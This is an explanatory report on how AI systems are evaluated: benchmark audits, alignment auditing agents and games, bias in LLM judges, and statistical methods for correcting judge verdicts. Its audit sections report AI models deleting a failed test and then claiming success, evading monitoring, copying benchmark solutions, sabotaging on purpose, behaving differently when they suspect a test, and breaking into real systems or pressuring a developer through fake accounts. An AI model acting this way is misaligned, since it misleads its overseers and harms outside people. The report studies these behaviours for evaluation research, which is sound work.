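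Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find overly strict tests. Each judge read the task's description and its tests, without seeing the project or the correct patch, and rated how far the tests went beyond the description. The researchers flagged a task only if both judges thought some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the two judges caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The rate of wrong flags may be higher on difficult tasks, because at least 90% of the leading agents had solved each of the sound ones.

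The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for those tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, since loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When Claude had to loosen the tests for unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches also passed. Counting all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks as correct would raise the leading agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

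This weakens METR's assumption about failed patches, but it could explain only a small part of the gap. If 12% of all patches were sound despite failing, and maintainers merged 40% of those, the merge rate would rise by about five percentage points, compared with an unadjusted gap of 35 points.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, says in *SWE-Bench Pro* that human experts clarified vague requests so that agents could solve them. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, argued against the switch. The writer had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found many faults. OpenAI published its own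 audit in July 2026 and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI first used an automated filter to examine each task's instructions, tests and earlier attempts by AI models. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken.

Investigator agents built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex then examined the flagged tasks. They could run the tests, read the project's files and study how earlier attempts had failed. This access matters because a task with vague instructions can still be fair if the surrounding code shows a competent programmer which convention to follow. When a solution is incomplete, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) requires its own auditing agent to check whether the missing parts were specified in the instructions or required only by the tests.

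The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space, while the hidden test expected two. An investigator agent could confirm this fault by writing a patch that follows the instructions and running the test on it. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

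Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They first formed their own view from the instructions, the tests and the project's original solution. They could then consult the automated analysis before choosing a label and a severity rating. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%, and OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

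### What the agents undercounted

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories: tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out requirements, instructions that mislead, and tests that check too little. Engineers chose the same category as the agents' review in 74% of cases. The Decoder describes this simply as agreement between the two sides, which readers could mistake for agreement on whether a task was broken. The two sides seem to have agreed on that more often, because OpenAI says "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. This presumably refers to the 200 tasks from the agents' review, since the engineers left 37 of the 286 out of their own total. If so, the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49.

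The engineers and agents differed most on tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label on about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 tasks (4.1%) in the agents' review. The engineers also gave a task several labels more often than the agents did.

Overly strict tests are probably easier for an agent to notice than tests that check too little, because a sensible patch that fails is evidence of a problem. When a test checks too little, an incomplete patch passes and nothing looks wrong, so the reviewer has to work out what the test leaves out. In an example from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one would pass.

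The filter probably missed some of these faults too. The audit on LessWrong used random tasks instead of preselected ones, and its author lists lenient tests among the most common problems. In OpenAI's audit, neither the agents nor the engineers looked at the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. The OpenAI percentages count all of these as sound, so they probably understate the share of broken tasks.

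The engineers could also read the automated analysis before choosing their labels, which may have increased the overlap between the two reviews. An independent comparison would have used judgments the engineers made before reading the analysis and included a sample of unflagged tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu's two LLM judges read all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and flagged 258 of them (35%) for overly strict tests alone, more than either of OpenAI's reviews found for faults of any kind. But Aggarwal and Hu couldn't measure how often the judges wrongly flag tasks on this benchmark, because they had no set of its tasks known to be sound. The judges also caught only 78% of the benchmark's known strict tests, compared with 97% on the older benchmark. Each judge needed only one model call per task, so the pair could serve as a first filter that takes little compute, but someone would still have to check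 what they flagged.

### The benchmark's makers respond

A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited all the public tasks and reported the faults to the benchmark's makers, but got no reply. In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version of the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it and report repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89.

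After two rounds of repairs, the researchers ran two more audits. In the first, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and original solution, without running anything. In the second, four combinations of model and software attempted every task, and an LLM judge decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed. One task involved finding the names of installed Mac applications, and its fault became obvious when two capable agents followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but failed because the test expected `Sample`.

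Together, the two audits flagged 200 tasks as possibly flawed. 23 engineers then spent 404 hours deciding whether each flag was correct, and cited the line that supported each decision. That is about two hours per flagged task, and would cost roughly $27,000 in total at the median wage used above for the DevAI experts. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were mistaken claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Without the engineers, the researchers would have changed or dropped dozens of tasks unnecessarily.

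The researchers also tested the task instructions that engineers had rewritten. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, wrote a patch from the new instructions alone, and the researchers kept them only if the patch passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than a second opinion on whether the instructions look clear, although one successful patch doesn't show that every reasonable patch would pass.

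*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a similar division of labor for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents work on a command line. AI agents collected evidence of faults and proposed repairs, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which repairs to include in version 2.1.

Two audits of every task still missed many faults. In a final pass over all of SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers edited the instructions of another 116 tasks. Most edits added a small requirement that the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or the order of a list.

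| Review of the 731 public tasks | Tasks examined in detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 | 200 broken |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 286 | 249 broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two LLM judges | 731 | 258 with overly strict tests |
| Dan and colleagues, audits and engineers | 731 | 480 repaired or removed |

The last total, 480 tasks, is far higher than OpenAI's mostly because it includes 247 tasks that mainly had problems with the grading software or its setup, such as a program that ran out of memory. Another 21 had miscellaneous changes. The remaining 212 had faults in the instructions or tests. They make up 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. The totals can't show whether the two audits found the same tasks, but the similar figure is reassuring because OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark. According to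 The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

A correct test can also pass work that the agent didn't do. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. A state check or unit test can't detect the copying because the copied code works, but a judge that reads the trajectory can see where the code came from. The benchmark's new version blocks internet access while the agent works, then grades the patch on a clean copy of the project.

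The repaired tests are now easy for the best models. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which builds on criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for judging whether code is ready to merge. A patch that fails an essential criterion gets no credit. The two scores can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks use different tasks and the second score isn't a merge rate. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. Still, the low score suggests that late-2026 models can have trouble meeting maintainers' standards even when they solve nearly every task on another benchmark.

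## Audits of model misbehaviour by people and by agents

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted tendencies in a model, such as deception, flattery or a hidden goal. Someone judging a patch or a medical answer starts with an existing output, but an auditor often has to set up a situation in which the model might misbehave and then decide whether it did. This is because a model may mislead users only under pressure, so its ordinary conversations could show no sign of the problem.

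An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be harmless or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The implanted problem is the reference label.

### Finding a hidden goal

Anthropic first gave such a game to teams of human researchers. The model had a hidden goal that it had been trained to keep secret. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent called the investigator. The investigator could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which partly reveal a model's internal workings.

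In one investigation, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then tested and confirmed this. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were essential for winning the game.

A single investigation found the hidden goal only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because the agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigations in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. That is a modest gain, since just four independent investigations with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). The investigations probably shared blind spots, like the nine judges on Kohli's panel, or the pooling step missed some correct answers.

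People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics. An agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure whether a tool helps by running the agent many times with and without it. However, the agent sometimes fails in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps the agent may not help people. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

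Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. The models don't admit to the behavior when asked. Each behavior appears in an average of four models, trained in different ways, so an agent is less likely to do well just because its designers knew one particular target.

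Anthropic has also tested a light version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. A human auditor and an auditing agent work together on five models and predict which are saboteurs. Three of the five have learned to delete data, break code or answer unhelpfully, mainly when Anthropic's staff use them. None has learned to hide its sabotage from auditors, so the test sets only a minimum standard, and an audit that passes it could still miss a model that tries to avoid detection.

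### Petri and Bloom

The 2025 work included two other agents. The evaluation agent starts with a behavior that a researcher names, then writes and runs a test for it. Its test distinguished models with the implanted behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The red-teaming agent isn't given a behavior to look for. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person has to read the many possibly worrying transcripts it produces.

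Anthropic similarly divides the work between its open tools Petri and Bloom. It lists Petri among the tools that measure common failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

A researcher can use Petri to test whether a model conceals its own mistakes. The researcher describes a situation, such as an accounting assistant discovering an error in a report it has already sent. An auditor model plays the manager, makes up the contents of the email and accounting systems, and adapts the conversation to what the tested model does. A judge model then reads each transcript and scores it for deception and other concerns, and the researcher reads the transcripts that look worst.

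With Bloom, the researcher describes a behavior, such as concealing a mistake, instead of a situation, and a model writes many different scenarios that might provoke the behavior. Further model calls simulate the scenarios with the model under test. A judge model scores each transcript, and the scores give an estimate of how often the behavior occurs. People score a sample of the transcripts to check the judge.

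A low score from either tool can mean that the model behaves well, that the scenarios failed to elicit the behavior, or that the judge missed it. Testing the tool on a model with the behavior implanted shows whether the whole process works, but not which step failed. To find that out, people have to read high-scoring transcripts for false alarms and low-scoring ones for behavior the judge missed.

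### A judge that joins the scene

*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* has one agent both create the situation and collect the evidence. Researchers at the game company KRAFTON tested it in a life-simulation game about a family of five, in which the judge plays a family member. The 32 criteria for how the other characters should behave include whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so, and whether a guardian responds sensibly when a child wants to do something dangerous.

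For each criterion, the judge looks up the characters and recent events, plans a situation, and acts it out using the same speech and actions as any other character. A separate model call first checks each planned line to keep the judge from giving away the answer. To test how a character named Jiyeon handles danger, for example, the judge may tell her that Minjun is reaching for the big kitchen knife. It isn't allowed to warn Minjun itself, because the test is meant to find out whether Jiyeon would. To pass the coffee request, the character must fetch the coffee or offer a concrete alternative, rather than just give a friendly "yes".

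The researchers compared this judge with two offline judges, which worked from recordings of sessions without staged situations. The LLM judge read the recording, while the offline agent judge could also search it and reread events. All three used GPT-5.4 mini and the same rules for pass, fail and insufficient evidence.

| | Offline LLM judge | Offline agent judge | Online agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
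| Cases with a pass or fail verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Cases with a verdict, conflict criteria only | 19% | 22% | 100% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Share of human passes identified | 64% | 51% | 82% |
| Share of human fails identified | 8% | 32% | 60% |

Being able to search the recording did not help the offline agent judge reach more verdicts, because the events it was looking for, insults and broken promises, are rare in ordinary sessions.

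The agreement rates count "insufficient evidence" as a wrong answer, even when the recording does not contain enough evidence for a verdict. The published figures suggest that when the offline agent judge gave a verdict, it was right about as often as the online judge. The online judge's advantage therefore came from having evidence on more criteria, not from interpreting that evidence better.

All three judges were also scored against the same human labels, although only the online sessions contained staged situations. If the labelers based their verdicts on those sessions, the offline judges had little chance of matching them.

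Even 70% is only moderately good. People labeled 144 of the 258 cases as fails, so a judge that failed everything would have scored 56%, more than either offline judge. The online judge missed 40% of the fails, and it matched people only a third of the time on memory criteria, which often depend on events long before the staged scene. However, the online judge tested all 32 criteria in parallel in about 21 minutes, while a human designer would need about an hour to try one situation for each.

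### Harmful intimacy in ordinary chat

An ordinary message can provoke some kinds of misbehavior. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage people to treat them as human, become attached to them or keep talking longer than they need to. The benchmark came out in May 2026, and the October version covers 26 models.

Each model replies to 969 opening messages, either taken directly or rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then checks whether the reply breaks a particular rule. The nine rules include not claiming to have a body or hobbies, not giving unsolicited praise, and correcting users who seem to think they are talking to a person. There are 3,147 checks in total.

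In two studies, pairs of human annotators labeled the same replies as the judges did. Each cell shows the agreement rate, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| | First study, 90 replies | Second study, 180 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 88.9% (0.76) | 86.7% (0.73) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | 86.7% (0.71) | 82.2% (0.65) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | 86.7% (0.72) | 79.4% (0.59) |
| GPT-5.4 and a person | 81.1% (0.60) | 71.7% (0.44) |

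In these comparisons of single verdicts, Claude agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other. The second study has 20 replies for each rule, so its results show which rules are harder for the judge to apply. Claude matched people 97.5% of the time on claims of a human body or past, but only 70% of the time on flattery, where two people agreed on 90% of the replies. Recognizing flattery requires deciding how much praise the user's message deserved, and all three models had difficulty with this.

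These figures may be too favorable to Claude. The annotators belonged to the research group, and the researchers had reworded the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own understanding. Outsiders might interpret the rules differently, and the other two judges used wording adjusted for Claude.

### Judges from the same developer

Claude Opus 4.6 was also judging models from its own company, Anthropic. Evidence on whether LLM judges prefer their own chat answers is mixed, but such a bias could make Anthropic's models look safer than they are. Huang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same replies.

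GPT-5.4 reported more violations than Claude for every model, so a lower score from Claude isn't evidence of favoritism by itself. The researchers instead measured whether the difference was larger for Anthropic's models:

extra leniency = (GPT-5.4's rate − Claude's rate, for Anthropic's models) − (GPT-5.4's rate − Claude's rate, for other models)

This came to 5.6 percentage points. The same calculation with Gemini in place of GPT-5.4 gave 4.3 points. Most of this wasn't favoritism toward Anthropic, because Claude treated other companies' well-behaved models in much the same way. After allowing for this, a difference of about 4 points remained in the comparison with GPT-5.4. That doesn't prove that Claude was the biased judge, because the other models include OpenAI's, and GPT-5.4 could have produced some of the difference by being lenient with them.

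The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. All of them gave Grok 4.7 the lowest violation rate, and even Claude found violations in 13.8% of Grok's checks, compared with 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rates themselves varied more between judges. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of replies for trying to prolong the conversation, while Claude flagged 49%. A developer can reasonably use its own model to compare systems whose violation rates differ widely, but it shouldn't present the resulting rates as independent of the judge.

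### Training for a judge's approval

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, and a model trained for a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's errors. If a judge overrates confident answers, training will reward confident answers even when they are wrong. The same is true of human judges. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that flattery and claims of special understanding reliably get positive feedback from users, so a model trained on that feedback can learn to flatter. A judge's accuracy on a model before such training therefore doesn't show how accurate the judge will be afterwards.

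### Rare behavior

An audit can miss a rare behavior just by chance. If a behavior appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that none of n independent conversations contains it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

An audit of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing a behavior that appears in one of every 1,000 conversations on average. With 3,000 conversations, the chance falls to 5%. These figures assume a perfect judge and test conversations that resemble real use.

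*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sessions. In 10,000 sessions with 200 severe cases, it would flag 180 correctly and 490 wrongly. Only 27% of its flags would be right, so people or a better judge would have to review them.

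Researchers often limit costs by using cheap judges first and expensive ones later. For EUDAIMONIA, a small Qwen model searched 1.4 million English conversations for messages, then GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus 4.6 examined what was left, which produced 1,047 candidates. Running Claude on every conversation would have been far too expensive, but this meant Claude never checked the cases that the weaker models had discarded.

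Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss an incident because some transcripts never reach a judge. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to other organizations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

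Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search, because one that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

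### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well because it suspects someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it pressured a real developer through fake accounts to approve malicious code.

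Anthropic and AISI both investigated and found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested. A transcript of good behaviour may look the same in either case, so having more judges read it won't necessarily settle the question.

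A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. The Claude models that broke into real systems had been told in their instructions that they could not reach anything outside the simulation. They might have been more careful if they had known the systems were real, so their transcripts are uncertain evidence of how they would act in ordinary use.

Realistic material makes a test harder to recognize, but it is difficult to know when it is realistic enough. Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten, and asked which was real. They chose correctly only 29% of the time. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell the two kinds apart, but people who were guessing would have been right about half the time. The participants seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a model might notice the difference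 too.

Developers can also train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the opening messages were public, had the lowest violation rates on both the public messages and the private conversations. Any prior exposure to the public messages therefore probably doesn't fully explain their good results on them. But keeping a test private doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

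### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

People outside a company can also judge the company's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder problems. One limitation it names is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

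In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. A conclusion based on limited abilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

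The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that one of the safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but they still thought the overall risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report for their review, so they were in much the same position as an LLM judge given a fixed text. They could find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument and evidence, but not problems that Anthropic had failed to record. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also drawn on outside research and its own measurements of the model's abilities.

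Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed before publication. Still, a reviewer that depends on a company for access may have a reason to be gentle. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

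METR had much more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of relying on confidential evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material, but readers can't check how well that material supports them. METR adds that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what it meant. Another expert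 with the same access might have reached a different verdict.

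## Correcting cheap verdicts with a small human sample

A developer with 10,000 chat answers or audit transcripts can have a model judge all of them, but can usually afford human verdicts on only a few hundred. The model's pass rate may be too high if the model is lenient or too low if it is strict, while the human pass rate is imprecise because the sample is small. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two, which researchers have since applied to LLM judges. For an average such as a pass rate, this method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

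### The model's pass rate plus a correction

The method starts with the model's pass rate and adds an estimate of how far people would move it:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The model's verdict f(x) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and y is the human verdict on the same scale. The first average covers all N outputs, and the second covers the n outputs that a person also judged.

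Suppose the model passes 70% of the 10,000 outputs and people judge a random 200 of them, with these results:

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| Model fails | 3% | 25% | 28% |
| Total | 63% | 37% | 100% |

People passed 63% of the sample and the model passed 72%, so the correction is −9 percentage points. The corrected rate is 70 − 9 = 61%.

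The answer is lower than the human figure of 63% because the model passed 72% of the sample but only 70% of all the outputs. This suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than average, so the method lowers the human figure by the same two points.

The standard error has one part for each average:

standard error = √(variance of (y − f) / n + variance of f / N)

The difference y − f is −1 for 12% of the sample, +1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142. The variance of the model's verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.142/200 + 0.21/10,000), or 2.7 percentage points. For the human labels alone it is √(0.63 × 0.37/200), or 3.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 66% for the corrected estimate and from about 56% to 70% for the human labels alone.

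Without the model's verdicts, a standard error of 2.7 points would require about 320 human labels, roughly 60% more than the 200 used here. Having the model judge a million outputs would barely reduce the error further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

A refinement gives the model's verdicts less weight when they follow the human verdicts less closely. The best weight here is about 0.71, which gives a rate of 61.6% with a standard error of 2.5 points, the precision of about 360 human labels alone. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. In practice the developer has to estimate the weight from the same human labels, which adds some error when there are few.

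### What the method assumes

The method works even with an inaccurate judge, though the interval will be wider. The human sample must come from the same population as the rest of the outputs. If the developer chose 200 outputs that looked interesting, or took them from last month's users, the −9 points might not apply to the others.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes that the judge must also be independent of the labeled sample. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 human verdicts, the two will differ little on those outputs but possibly more on others. The developer can avoid this problem by tuning the prompt on one set of labels and calculating the correction from another.

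A correction that works for one AI system may be wrong for another, because a judge can be lenient with one and strict with the other. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) demonstrates the problem with simulated improvements to Claude Sonnet, made by correcting some of its wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Every version was then graded against GPT-4's answers instead of the official ones. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, but the ranking was still badly distorted, because a version lost credit when it corrected a mistake that GPT-4 had also made.

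The interval formula also needs a reasonably large sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which studies a related correction, warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the human-labeled set is small.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the true ones, then however many outputs the model judges, each human label can be worth at most this many:

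maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their best-known result concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The reason is easiest to see by counting mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches 60 of the wrong answers, it has missed 40, so its other 60 mistakes must be false alarms. The number of false alarms always equals the number of wrong answers caught, so half of the judge's "fail" verdicts are wrong. Its agreement rate is 90% whatever it catches, but its value varies a lot:

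| Judge with 90% agreement | Wrong answers caught | False alarms | Most that one human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 1 label |
| Catches half | 50 of 100 | 50 | 1.25 labels |
| Catches all | 100 of 100 | 100 | 1.8 labels |

The halving limit doesn't apply to the first worked example, because the judge agreed with people 85% of the time and the evaluated model's pass rate was about 61%. The general limit still applies, and since ρ² is 0.46 in this example, the maximum gain is 1.84. The gains of 1.6 and 1.8 calculated above are both below that.

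The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, random sampling and a method that is right on average. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's pass rate also makes sense only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is easier, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle cut that number to a quarter. This favors agent judges, because running a program or opening a file can make a verdict much easier to reach.

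With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the maximum gain stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gains somewhat.

Developers often want to know which of two systems is better and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the same correction to the difference between two systems' scores on each item. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels. The paper tests this on six sets of machine translations.

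### A correction that can waste human labels

Another common correction uses the human sample only to measure the judge's error rates. If s is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, α is the share of bad outputs that it passes, and q is its overall pass rate, then:

corrected rate = (q − α) / (s − α)

In the example, s is 60/63, α is 12/37 and q is 0.70, so the estimate is 60%. Its standard error is about 4 points, larger than the 3.4 points from the human labels alone. This method doesn't use the most direct evidence in the sample, which is that people passed 63% of it.

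*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this second correction on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, with eight models judging one another's answers. Even under ideal conditions, only six of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as simply having people check a random sample. On an exam with images, none of the pairings saved labels.

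Even the six successful pairings saved money only if human labels were expensive enough to offset the judge's fees. The break-even price per human label was about 9 cents for the best pairing and $21.55 for the worst.

These results don't rule out using judges to save labels, because the weighted version of the first method would do better with the same kind of data. The second method has an advantage when the human sample comes from a different source than the outputs being evaluated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this method can stay unbiased even if the sample contains a different mix of good and bad outputs, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

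### Sending uncertain cases to a better judge

A correction improves the estimate of the overall pass rate but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. A developer who needs better individual verdicts can accept the cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other cases to a stronger model, an agent judge or a person.

The developer needs to decide how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold with about 400 to 500 human-labeled cases. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it in steps. At each step, they calculate the highest plausible rate at which people would disagree with the accepted verdicts, and they stop before it exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate. For example, if people disagree with 10 of 100 accepted verdicts, the true disagreement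 rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, so a developer who tolerates 15% should not lower the threshold further.

Using the observed 10% instead would be risky. Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with Chatbot Arena voters and repeated the test on 1,000 random data splits. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, they reached the target in only 54% of the splits. When they applied the cautious rule to a chain of three models ending with GPT-4, they reached it in 91%.

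The cautious rule left 37% of the cases without a verdict. People also found such cases harder. In a related test, an average of 82% of people sided with the majority on cases the models declined to judge, compared with 90% on cases the models did judge. One person's verdict may therefore not settle a case that reaches the end of the chain.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how much escalation saves. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. It costs less than 0.5% as much as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers had JEV compare pairs of answers in both orders, and sent a pair to GPT-6 if JEV's average probability for its choice was below a threshold. For the first two tests, they used 96 other pairs to choose a threshold of 0.9. For the live test, they chose the threshold using 100 labeled pairs from each of two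 new collections.

| Test | Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | JEV, then GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 25% | 92.4% correct | 93.7% correct | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 65% | 93.0% correct | 92.2% correct | 67% |
| Live test | 570 | 74% | 90.2% correct | 90.2% correct | 76% |

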